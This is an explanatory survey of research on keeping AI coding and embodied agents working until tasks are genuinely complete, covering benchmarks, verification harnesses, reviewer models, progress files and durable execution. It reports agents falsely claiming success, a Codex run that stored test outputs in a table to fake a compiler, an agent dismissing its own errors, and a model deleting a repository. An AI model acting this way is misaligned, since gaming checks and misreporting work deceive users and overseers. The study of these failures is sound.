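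Version 2.0 does not include the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these and four other models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Falling short of that standard could mean that an agent stopped early or that it did the work badly.

### Counting verified work

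With a broad task, people can disagree about how much work remains. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, avoid this problem by asking for a fixed number of items. In the main part of their benchmark, PushBench, an agent searches a software project for, say, 50 files or other items that fit a description, and submits each one it finds. A verifier accepts or rejects each submission. If *D* is the set of distinct items submitted and *V*(*x*) is 1 when the verifier accepts item *x*, the task is complete only when

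|{*x* ∈ *D* : *V*(*x*) = 1}| ≥ *N*,

where *N* is the requested number. Submitting the same item twice adds nothing. The researchers kept the individual items fairly easy, so that a failure would be more likely to reflect a lack of persistence, or a failure to keep track of progress, than an inability to do the work.

These 36 search tasks require agents to find 10 to 100 items and allow 30 to 180 steps. The verifier's record shows whether an agent stopped early or used up its steps. The table shows results for three models in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and for two of them in Letta/MemGPT, which adds a memory outside the context window.

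| Model and harness | Reached the number | Stopped early | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, LangGraph | 3 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Letta/MemGPT | 0 | 32 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, LangGraph | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4, LangGraph | 6 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4, Letta/MemGPT | 26 | 10 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 mini had nearly the same pass rate in both harnesses but failed for different reasons. In LangGraph it never stopped early, and used up its steps mostly by resubmitting items. In Letta/MemGPT it submitted far fewer duplicates but almost always stopped early. GPT-5.4 passed fewer tasks than the older GPT-4.1 in LangGraph because it stopped early much more often. In Letta/MemGPT, GPT-5.4 passed 26 tasks. Each model attempted each task only once per harness, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 32 early stops is large.

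PushBench also includes tasks made up of 3 to 20 small jobs, such as checking a data file or correcting a record. None of the three models completed any of these tasks in LangGraph or in a simple harness that the researchers built. Harnesses that tracked progress outside the model did much better on both parts of the benchmark.

Cai and colleagues also gave the hardest search tasks to two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items and three of nine that asked for 100. Telling the agents to keep a checklist of accepted items and the number remaining did not change the success rates. If finding 100 items were like succeeding twice in a row at finding 50, each agent would have completed about five of the nine larger tasks. With so few tasks, the difference between five and three could be chance.

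### False reports and failures to stop

An agent may also complete a task and fail to stop. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with embodied agents, which in this case control a body moving through a simulated house. In a typical task, the agent has to find a lamp and turn it on. It sees only the view from its own position, and nothing tells it whether an action has worked. It must end each episode by reporting the result. The researchers recorded separately whether the agent had achieved the goal and whether it had also reported this correctly.

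Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each achieved the goal in about 40% of the 1,000 episodes. Doubao achieved the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL often kept moving after it had succeeded. In 201 of the 399 episodes where it achieved the goal, it used up its remaining steps without making a report. A benchmark that scored only the final result would count this over-persistence as an inability to do the task.

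Other models falsely reported success, GPT-5.4 in 54% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 70%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had not moved closer to its target or changed any object that mattered. These agents had done far less than those that left the legal task more than 80% complete. They may have misread the scene or used the report as a default way to end the episode, but we can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

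These rates probably don't apply to coding agents. The tasks allowed between 5 and 40 steps, and the agents had to judge their success from images, while a coding agent can run a test and read the result. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents when their path was blocked or an object was out of reach. With this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its success rate rose by only 0.9 points. Instead, it more often ran out of steps without reporting, so the drop in false reports alone would overstate how much it improved.

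### What the time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. They then estimated how long a task would take people if the model had a 50% chance of completing it, which was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also gives the task length for an 80% chance of success.

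METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with an earlier average of about seven months.

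Such long horizons are hard to measure precisely. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long a person would need for them instead of timing anyone. The November update added much longer tasks so that the test can measure stronger models, but it is still hard to time people on work that takes a week or more.

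Like any score for completed tasks, the time horizon depends on both ability and persistence. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR set the models no time limit and gave them a generous allowance of tokens, so they could fail only by submitting a wrong answer. Unfinished and incorrect submissions therefore shorten the horizon equally. A long horizon implies that a model usually keeps working for as long as tasks of that length require, at least in METR's harness, but a short one may reflect a lack of ability rather than early stopping.

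The time horizon also doesn't measure how long a model works by the clock. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded for more than 30 hours in Anthropic's tests, but a comment in *tdko's shortform*, an online discussion of these measurements, gives its time horizon as 113 minutes.

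## How do tests and other checks keep an agent from finishing too soon?

A developer can make an agent less likely to stop early without changing the model. The weakest method is to tell the model to continue until it finishes the task. A harness can also restart a model that stops, or keep its own list of the remaining work. Stricter harnesses accept the model's claim that it has finished only when tests pass, a second model approves the work, or recorded evidence supports the claim.

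Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways to check an agent's work. They ran seven coding models on parts of Terminal-Bench and of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. With no added checks, the models solved on average 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to or subtracted from those averages, with ranges where a method had several versions.

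| Method | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost compared with no added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12 times |
| Rejecting the agent's claim of completion | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76 times |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 times |

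These scores measure solved tasks, so they don't separate early stops that a method prevented from errors it caught in finished work. The effects also varied by model. On Terminal-Bench, the best version of rejecting claims added 17.9 points for DeepSeek V4-Pro and nothing for GLM-5.2.

### Instructions and automatic re-prompting

OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* gives developers a sample instruction for making a model persist. The instruction tells the model not to end its turn while the task is incomplete or "an authorized next step" remains, and to account for every part of the request. It also tells the model to stay within the scope of the task and makes an exception for destructive or irreversible steps.

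An instruction to check the work still lets the model decide when to stop, and its measured effect is small. Zhang and colleagues told agents to run what they had made, inspect the output and fix any defects. This instruction worked better in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's request. It could also do harm. On one task, Qwen3.7-Max tested a deployment even without the instruction. With it, the model deleted the repository to prepare for another test, lost a script that the deployment needed, and failed the task, which it otherwise passed.

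Automatic re-prompting partly takes the decision to stop away from the model. GitHub's autopilot mode, for example, restarts the loop unless the model has marked the task complete. Developers often call this arrangement a "Ralph loop". *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent does this: at the end of a turn, the harness inserts a prepared prompt, either an instruction to continue or a notice that the budget has run out. According to OpenAI's *Prompting* documentation, the goal the user types is both the starting prompt and the criterion for completion. *Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (Vaughan, 2026) lists four ways the loop can end: the agent decides it has achieved the goal, the budget runs out, the user intervenes, or the agent meets an obstacle it can't resolve, such as missing credentials.

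Codex judges for itself whether it has achieved the goal, so a mistaken judgement still ends the loop. A harness can instead reject the agent's first claim of completion, whether or not the work is done. When Zhang and colleagues did this without telling the agents what was wrong, the agents typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in at least 86% of cases. Some of these changes fixed real faults, but the extra work raised the cost by about half or more.

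The way a model signals completion can itself cause failures. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) replayed 336 recorded runs under two stopping rules. When the harness relied on a marker in the model's reply, 114 runs ended correctly, 8 ended because the model falsely marked the task as complete, and 62 ended because the model wrote an ordinary reply without the marker and the harness closed the session. A rule that did not depend on the marker removed both failures and raised the number of correct endings to 164, just under half of the runs.

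### A checklist outside the model

An agent that can't finish may still make no progress. Cai and colleagues showed this on PushBench, the benchmark that requires a fixed number of verified items, by comparing three controllers, each with three models in two harnesses. A controller is the part of the harness that decides what to do with each action the model proposes. The standard controller carries out the action. The second also blocks any attempt to finish while the count is too low. The third also keeps a record of progress and uses it to redirect the agent.

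| Controller | Search tasks completed | Tasks made up of small jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3–31% | 0% |
| Blocks early finishes | 3–47% | 0% |
| Also tracks progress | 69–78% | 25–50% |

Blocking early finishes helped little because agents often used the extra steps to repeat themselves. With GPT-5.4 in LangGraph, blocking raised the success rate on search tasks only from 17% to 22%, and about three-quarters of the submissions were duplicates.

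For search tasks, the progress-tracking controller stores every item the agent has submitted and every page of search results it has seen. If the agent requests a page again, the controller supplies the next unseen page, and it also removes duplicates from each submission. Cai and colleagues tested these parts separately with GPT-4.1 in LangGraph. Blocking early finishes had a success rate of 39%, and removing duplicates did no better. Tracking pages raised the rate to 44%. The full controller, which also keeps a buffer of items the agent has seen so that it can submit them, reached 72%, so some of the gain comes from the controller doing part of the agent's work.

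For tasks made up of small jobs, a second version of the controller records which jobs are pending, attempted or passed. If an agent keeps inspecting the same files, the controller sends it back to the first unfinished job. After an edit, it steers the agent towards running the checker. The success rate was 50% with GPT-4.1 mini, 29% with GPT-4.1 and 25% with GPT-5.4. Letta/MemGPT, which has a general memory but no controller of this kind, did better with the two stronger models, reaching 50% with GPT-4.1 and 46% with GPT-5.4.

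The zeros in the table also reflect how basic the two harnesses were. In a further test on small code repairs, the controller raised the harnesses' success rate from 0% to between 38% and 42%. But Aider, an established coding agent, completed 92% of the same tasks with or without the controller. A checklist may therefore add less to a well-developed coding agent than the PushBench results suggest. It also works only if each item can be checked during the run, which isn't possible for many tasks.

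### Tests that must pass

In software projects, the check is often a test suite. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Stop hook that can run a script whenever Claude finishes a turn. A developer can use it to run the tests and keep Claude working if any fail.

*Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes a check for an agent that writes computer-verified proofs. When the agent stops calling tools, the harness checks that the file has compiled since its last edit, then looks for a finished proof of each requested theorem. If either condition isn't met, the harness reports what is missing to the agent and continues the loop. After three consecutive replies without a tool call, the harness ends the run and records a failure.

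A loop of this kind also needs a budget and a way out for an agent that can't proceed. The following version has all three:

```
history = instructions + list of tools + task

repeat:
    if the budget is used up:
        return "out of budget", work so far, last failed check

    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history

    if reply reports a blocked task:
        return "blocked", reason, work so far

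    if reply contains a tool call:
        result = run the tool
        add result to history
    else:
        passed, problems = check(task, workspace)
        if passed:
            return "complete", work
        if the last three checks found the same problems:
            return "stalled", problems, work so far
        add problems and "Continue." to history
```

In the migration, the check would search all 100 files for the old library and run the project's tests. When the agent stopped at file 30, the harness would send it a list of the other 70 files. The developer can see from the four labels how the run ended, and so won't mistake an unfinished migration for a complete one.

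The "stalled" exit exists because an agent doesn't always make progress after a rejection. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a harness that blocks actions that violate a set policy. On one task, the agent kept trying blocked actions instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five attempts. The "blocked" exit could let an agent that tends to stop early quit without good reason. The harness can require evidence of the obstacle, but deciding when a task is hopeless is harder.

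Strict checks can also reduce false reports without getting more work done. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) divides a goal into stages, each with a test that the harness must run and pass before it can report success. The system falsely reported success in 0.95% of 1,050 runs on coding tasks, compared with 25.05% for a similar system that didn't enforce the tests. But an audit of the planned tests stopped 866 of the runs before the agent had done anything. In the 750 runs on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the system never succeeded, though it claimed success five times. The overall rate of false reports was therefore low mostly because the system rarely claimed success.

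### A second model as reviewer

Many requirements have no ready-made test, and an agent that writes its own may explain away a bad result. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs by one agent on a version of Terminal-Bench. In three of them, the agent noticed a discrepancy, blamed it on something outside its own work, such as a defect in its test program, and stopped. In all three, the grader then failed the item the agent had dismissed.

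Claude Code's goal command uses a different model to decide whether the work is finished. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the user's condition and the conversation so far, then judges whether Claude has met the condition, Claude hasn't met it yet, or the condition is impossible to meet. If Claude hasn't met it yet, Claude gets the model's reason as guidance for the next turn. If Claude replies several times in a row without using a tool, the harness stops the loop and returns control to the user.

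This evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what Claude has shown in the conversation. Anthropic advises users to name a measurable result, say how Claude should prove it, and list anything that must not change. For the migration, the condition might be that a search of all 100 files finds no use of the old library, that every test passes, and that Claude hasn't edited the tests. With a vaguer condition, the evaluator might accept a search of only the folder Claude had finished.

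An evaluator can also keep an agent working when more work can't help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, an essay for the investment firm a16z, Li (2026) gave Claude Code the goal of a perfect speed score for a web page, but added a delay that limited the score to about 89. Claude reached 89 after spending $1.40. At around the fifth attempt, it correctly concluded that the goal was impossible, but the evaluator sent it back 14 times. Claude spent another $2.84 without improving the score. This was a single run, but it shows that an evaluator may not declare a goal impossible even when it has that option.

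There is stronger evidence for reviewers that can inspect the work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer started with a fresh context and could run its own checks in the agent's workspace, but could not change the work. In one task, an agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and the new version passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original format left out. The agent corrected this and passed the benchmark's grader. The same inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work of all seven coding models, so a useful reviewer doesn't have to be the strongest model available.

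In one reviewing design, a second round of review raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.6%, but four rounds raised it only to 66.1%.

Researchers disagree about how much the reviewer should see. *StateAct* (2026), which describes an agent for desktop software, gives the reviewer only the task and access to the machine, so the agent's account of its work can't sway the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues tested reviewers with and without the agent's full history and found neither consistently better. When the reviewer worked from the task requirements, adding the history raised the gain from review on Terminal-Bench from 6.9 to 9.5 points but lowered it on SWE-bench from 6.6 to 3.9.

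### Claims that cite recorded evidence

The strictest method requires the agent to point to the evidence for each claim. *When May an Agent Stop?* calls its version Evidence-Carrying Termination. The harness keeps a record of every tool call and its result. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate made up of claims in the form

(item, value, evidence, calculation).

In the migration, the certificate might give the number of files that still use the old library as the item, 0 as the value, a particular search in the record as the evidence, and a count of the matches as the calculation. A program that doesn't use a language model then checks the certificate against a list of requirements that the agent didn't write. It confirms that the certificate covers every required item, that the cited tool calls exist and succeeded, and that they cover the right things, so a search of a single folder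 would fail. Finally, the program repeats the calculation and compares the result with the agent's value. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

The main experiment used 22 small data tasks, such as looking up a value or ranking totals. Each run started with either all the evidence the agent needed or some of it missing. In the 66 runs with missing evidence, Evidence-Carrying Termination cut unsupported early stops from 40 with an ordinary controller to none. Across all 132 runs, 97 ended with a supported answer, compared with 92 with the ordinary controller. The difference of five could be chance, but the stricter rule did not reduce the number of supported answers. It used about 0.9 more decision turns and 4,700 more tokens per run.

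The experiment also had a language model read the whole record before allowing the agent to stop. The model let 18 of the 66 incomplete runs end without a supported answer, and blocked 21 of the 66 complete runs from ending. Only 64 of the 132 runs ended with a supported answer. On tasks like these, where a program can recompute the answer, an exact check was more reliable than this model's judgement.

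The experiment favoured the certificate, because most of the faults the researchers introduced matched something the program checks for. When they tried three kinds of fault from outside the original set, none of the 18 runs with certificates ended early, compared with 6 of 18 under the ordinary controller, but this is a small sample. The method also works only where a fixed set of calculations can produce the answer.

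A certificate shows that an answer follows from the record and meets the listed requirements, but not that the record is true, that the list is complete, or that the agent's actions were safe. The software that records tool results could be faulty or could falsify them. If nobody listed correct results as a requirement, a certificate for the migration could correctly establish that no file mentions the old library even though the new program produces wrong results. *Bounded Loops* (2026) accepts a similar limit, proving that its harness never reports completion only because the agent says it has finished, but not that the work is correct.

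### Passing the check without meeting the need

Every loop described so far ends when the work satisfies the check, which may not be when it satisfies the user. Deng sets out what would have to hold for the two to coincide. Let *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ be the conditions that the tests are meant to establish, and let *G* be the user's goal. A report of success is reliable if each test passes only when its condition holds, if the harness can't report success without running the tests, and if

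(*g*₁ and *g*₂ and … and *g*ₖ) implies *G*.

Good engineering can secure the second of these, but passing the tests shows that the agent met the goal only if whoever wrote the tests understood it. In Deng's system, a language model writes them. When the user asked for a program called hello.py, a weak model wrote tests for hellopy.py. Another task required a program to reject several kinds of dangerous file path, and the model reduced them to one test for an error message. The agent passed these tests and reported success, although it hadn't done what the user asked.

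Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the problem on 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system. The agent sees the full specification and a set of tests for individual features. A second set, which it never sees, combines the same features in the ways that the specification requires. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

Δ = *s*(visible) − *s*(held-out),

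where each *s* is the share of tests that the program passes.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

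The loop around the agent made this worse because it kept several versions of the program and selected the one with the highest score on the visible tests. It selected the table over an earlier version from the same run, a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between the visible and held-out pass rates as reward hacking, though they acknowledge that an agent can produce this kind unintentionally. The largest gaps were on the longest tasks. With each tenfold increase in program size, the gap exceeded by the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points, although size explained only about a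 fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in some settings the worst cases got worse. Sending an agent back to work can therefore raise its score on the visible tests without bringing the program closer to what the user needs.

### Better tests and independent review

One remedy is to show the agent more demanding tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better tests seem to help when an agent could do the work but had no signal that it was needed, and to help less when the work is too hard for it.

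Held-out tests can reveal faults that visible tests miss, even in carefully supervised work. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with the help of an established suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, a requirement the established suite had never tested.

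These tests remain independent only if the agent doesn't learn from them. An agent that can submit its work to the grader repeatedly, as in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, could gradually fit its work to the hidden tests. A developer can prevent this by withholding some tests until the loop has ended, but then the agent can't use those tests to improve its work. A small gap also doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the held-out tests are incomplete.

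Asking an agent to look for its own shortcuts gave inconsistent results. In an earlier study by the same group, agents reviewed their progress for signs of reward hacking whenever their score improved. The share of runs that improved the visible score without improving real performance fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on tasks about speeding up code for graphics processors, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

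The evidence for separate reviewers is more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues measured success with the benchmarks' own graders, so their gains don't just reflect agents learning to satisfy the reviewer. In a further test on games and other visual projects, people compared each result with one made without added checks. The share who preferred the reviewed version was 13 to 24 percentage points higher than the share who preferred the unchecked one. When the agent rechecked its own work, the margin was under 3 points.

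That study doesn't show how well a reviewer would catch memorised answers, because its agents didn't see the graders' tests. In *StateAct*, the reviewer guards against a related trick by finding the requested file itself and rejecting evidence that appears only in extra files the agent created. A reviewer could probably have caught the fake compiler just by writing a new test program and running it.

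## How does an agent continue the same task for days?

A task that takes days usually outlasts the context window it began in, and often the process that runs the agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 sessions per agent. Each new session starts with no memory of the previous one, so the project loses whatever the harness doesn't pass on.

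The next session needs the goal, the constraints, a record of finished work and the next step. In the file migration, the goal is for all 100 files to use the new library, and one constraint might be that the agent must not edit the tests. An agent that loses the goal may finish a smaller job than the user asked for, and one that loses only the constraint may edit the tests to finish the whole job.

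### Summaries and fresh starts

Over several days, a harness that uses compaction may summarise an agent's history many times, with each summary based partly on the one before. Osmani says the original goal loses detail along the way, and calls this the most common reason agents do things nobody asked for. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the rule against editing the tests, the rule has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten summaries.

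Inserting the rules into every request, as Anthropic advises, avoids this. A harness can also keep the full history outside the context window, as Anthropic's hosted service for agents does by logging every model output, tool call and result. The agent can then look up what a summary left out, but only if it detects that something is missing.

The harness can also clear the context window and start a fresh agent from written notes, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Sinha and colleagues found that old mistakes in an agent's history can lead to new ones, and a fresh agent starts without that history. But it knows only what the previous agent wrote down and has to spend time rereading the project.

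### Progress files and version control

These notes usually go in a progress file. For the migration, it might contain:

```
GOAL     All 100 files use the new library and every test passes.
RULES    Do not edit the tests.
DONE     Files 1-30. Their tests passed after the last edit.
FAILED   Automatic conversion of file 31 breaks its dates.
NEXT     Convert file 31 by hand, then go on to file 32.
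```

The line about file 31 saves the next agent from repeating a failed attempt that the finished code wouldn't reveal.

Osmani describes an Anthropic harness in which the first agent expands the user's request into a list of features and writes a script that sets up the project. Each later agent works on one feature, runs the tests, adds a note to the progress file and saves a new version of the code. Osmani advises developers to write down what counts as finished before work begins, so that an agent can't quietly change it partway through.

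A progress file can be wrong, as when Greenblatt's agents wrote that a whole project was complete and later agents believed them. Version control systems such as Git provide a partial check by storing successive versions of a project's files, called commits, each with a short message. An agent that reads "files 1–30 converted" can inspect the changes and rerun the tests. It can also return to an earlier version after a bad edit. But Git doesn't record why an agent made a choice unless the agent explains it, and it can't recover changes the agent never committed or reverse actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

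Agents that share a project can also use Git to divide the work. Course slides from UT Austin present a simplified version of Carlini's design. An agent claims a task by adding a small file named after the task to the shared project, and removes the file when it finishes. If two agents claim the same task, their changes conflict and the second has to try again. An agent that crashes would leave its claim behind, so the harness also needs a rule for when claims expire.

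### Recovering from a crash

A progress file contains only what the agent chose to write. Saved execution state is more exact because the harness records each step as it happens. *Pi Durable* (2026), Earendil's experimental package for building agents, saves a checkpoint at every step before the run moves on. If the process stops early, a new one opens the same storage and continues each unfinished step from its last checkpoint. It resends an interrupted request to the model, but repeats an interrupted tool call only if this is safe. Otherwise, it tells the model that the call was interrupted.

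Durable execution lets an agent continue the same task for days, even if its process fails along the way. Prakash (2026) explains in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* that the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again from the start but skips the steps that already have a recorded result. In Prakash's example, an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the process restarts during those three weeks, the agent doesn't need to ask for approval again.

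A crash between an action and its record can still do harm. Suppose the agent orders 500 parts and the supplier accepts, but the process dies before the harness saves the reply. After the restart, the record shows no order, so the harness repeats the step and orders another 500. If the harness instead recorded the order as placed before sending it, a crash in between would leave a record of an order the supplier never received. Such crashes may be rare, but a long project is more likely to have one. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of taking effect twice, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has about a 63% chance of repeating at least one.

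Repeating an action is harmless if the action is idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If *x* is the state of the world and *f* is the action, then

*f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).

Replacing a file's contents with a given text is idempotent, but adding a line to the end of the file isn't. A developer can make an order idempotent by giving it a fixed request ID:

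```
id = "part 17, order 1"

if the record has a result for id:
    use that result
else:
    result = order 500 parts, quoting id
    save result under id
```

If the process dies between the last two lines, the harness sends the order again with the same ID, and the supplier's system returns the original order instead of creating another. Pi Durable handles repeated requests to the agent itself the same way. This works for the parts order only if the supplier's system recognises the ID. If it doesn't, the agent should check for an existing order before placing another.

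Durable execution restores the information the agent had before the crash, which may be out of date. In Prakash's example, the supplier may raise the price after the agent has placed the order, so the agent has to check the current price as well as its own record.

### Waiting for other work

In a long project, programs that the model starts do much of the work, such as compiling a large program or running its tests. When one of these jobs starts, the harness saves the job's identifier and the location of its output. The model can then stop generating until there is something to act on. The harness must not treat this pause as the end of the task.

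The simplest way to follow a job is to check it at regular intervals, which programmers call polling. A model that checked a six-hour job every minute would make 360 calls and learn nothing new from nearly all of them. An ordinary program can do the checking with very little computation and wake the model when the job ends. Alternatively, the job can send a notification, or event, when it finishes or fails. But the notification could get lost, and a job that hangs will never send one. A timer covers both cases by waking the agent after a set period to read the latest output and decide whether the job is slow or stuck.

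When a job fails, the agent needs the error output, because restarting the job unchanged will often produce the same failure. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a loop that ran about 100 test files at a time and saved the errors from each failed test. One agent proposed a fix, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their suggestions. Some tests started about 10,000 processes or wrote gigabytes to disk, so asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough. Sumner limited the tests' memory and processing power, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

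### Agents that run indefinitely

Some agents have no final task. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents*, a guide published in November 2026, explains that an "always-on" agent spends most of its time asleep. When an event wakes it, it does some work, saves a record and goes back to sleep. It uses the same basic loop as any other agent, but the harness adds timers, an inbox for events, a memory that lasts between runs, permissions and an outbox.

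The inbox is a stored list to which each source adds its events, and a separate program takes events from it. The inbox tracks each event's status and can discard duplicates. This prevents simultaneous events from starting competing runs and prevents a crash from losing an event, both of which could happen if every source called the agent directly.

Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in these agents to better judgement in recent models and to falling costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost per solved task by 78%, while the saving on ordinary work was 40%.

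Wired found code for a similar "Persistent mode" in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex, according to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*. 凤凰网科技's *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wired's August report, explains that Codex's existing modes stop after minutes or hours even if the task is unfinished, while the new one would continue until someone puts it to sleep. The mode's instructions tell the agent to create follow-up tasks for itself after answering a request, using past sessions and what it knows about the user. The agent may also message the user unprompted, but only sparingly. The mode gives the agent no extra permissions, and the agent needs the user's approval to change anything outside the user's own system. OpenAI told Wired that it was testing the mode and had no immediate plans to release it. It is unclear whether the company has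 released it since.

An agent like this can't use a completion check to decide when to stop altogether. After finishing the migration, it might decide to tidy neighbouring files, then update their documentation. Each task could pass its own check while taking the agent further from anything the user wanted. Limits on its budget and permissions therefore matter more than for an agent with a single assigned task.

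### The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They rewrote it in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, so that a computer could check every step. The theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians had since been working to formalise it, which they expected to take years. Anthropic published the agents' result in September.

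People supplied very little of the mathematics during the run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement. But the agents relied on much earlier human work. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Lean's main library of mathematics and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

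The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that stores a project as a graph of mathematical statements. If an agent can prove statement A only by assuming B and C, it submits that proof, and B and C become open tasks that any agent can take. Once agents have proved both, the platform marks A as proved. A new agent can therefore find the goal, the finished work and the possible next steps in the graph, without relying on another agent's summary.

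Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, advise against having agents simply fill gaps in a shared set of files, because the agents' edits interfere with one another and a change to one file forces Lean to recheck every file that depends on it. Prove2Me therefore stores each statement separately from its proofs, and nobody can change a statement after publication.

Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but agents could still waste days trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false statement after arguing that a particular case would work. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the statement.

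The agents sometimes greatly overestimated the remaining work. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major step would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, one agent took just over two hours to complete a step that another had expected to take weeks. Greenblatt's agents made the opposite mistake by overstating their progress. Neither kind of report is a safe basis for deciding whether to continue, but in this project the graph showed which statements remained unproved.

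At about 10 p.m. on August 17, the platform marked the theorem as proved. One agent noticed that this conflicted with its reading from shortly before, and decided to query the platform again before drawing any conclusion. Another told Anthropic's staff that the result still needed an independent check, because Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, assuming that the statements it relied on were correct. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single project. One outside tool then confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement, and a second, independently written proof checker accepted every part.

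The finished proof is about 13 million lines long, partly because agents worked on statements in isolation. Claude's own assessment was that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another file, and that one basic result appears in more than 300 files. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project to formalise the theorem, told Anthropic that the proof was robust enough to build on. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* also reports Buzzard's view that the result shows what formalisation can now do but reveals nothing about mathematics itself.

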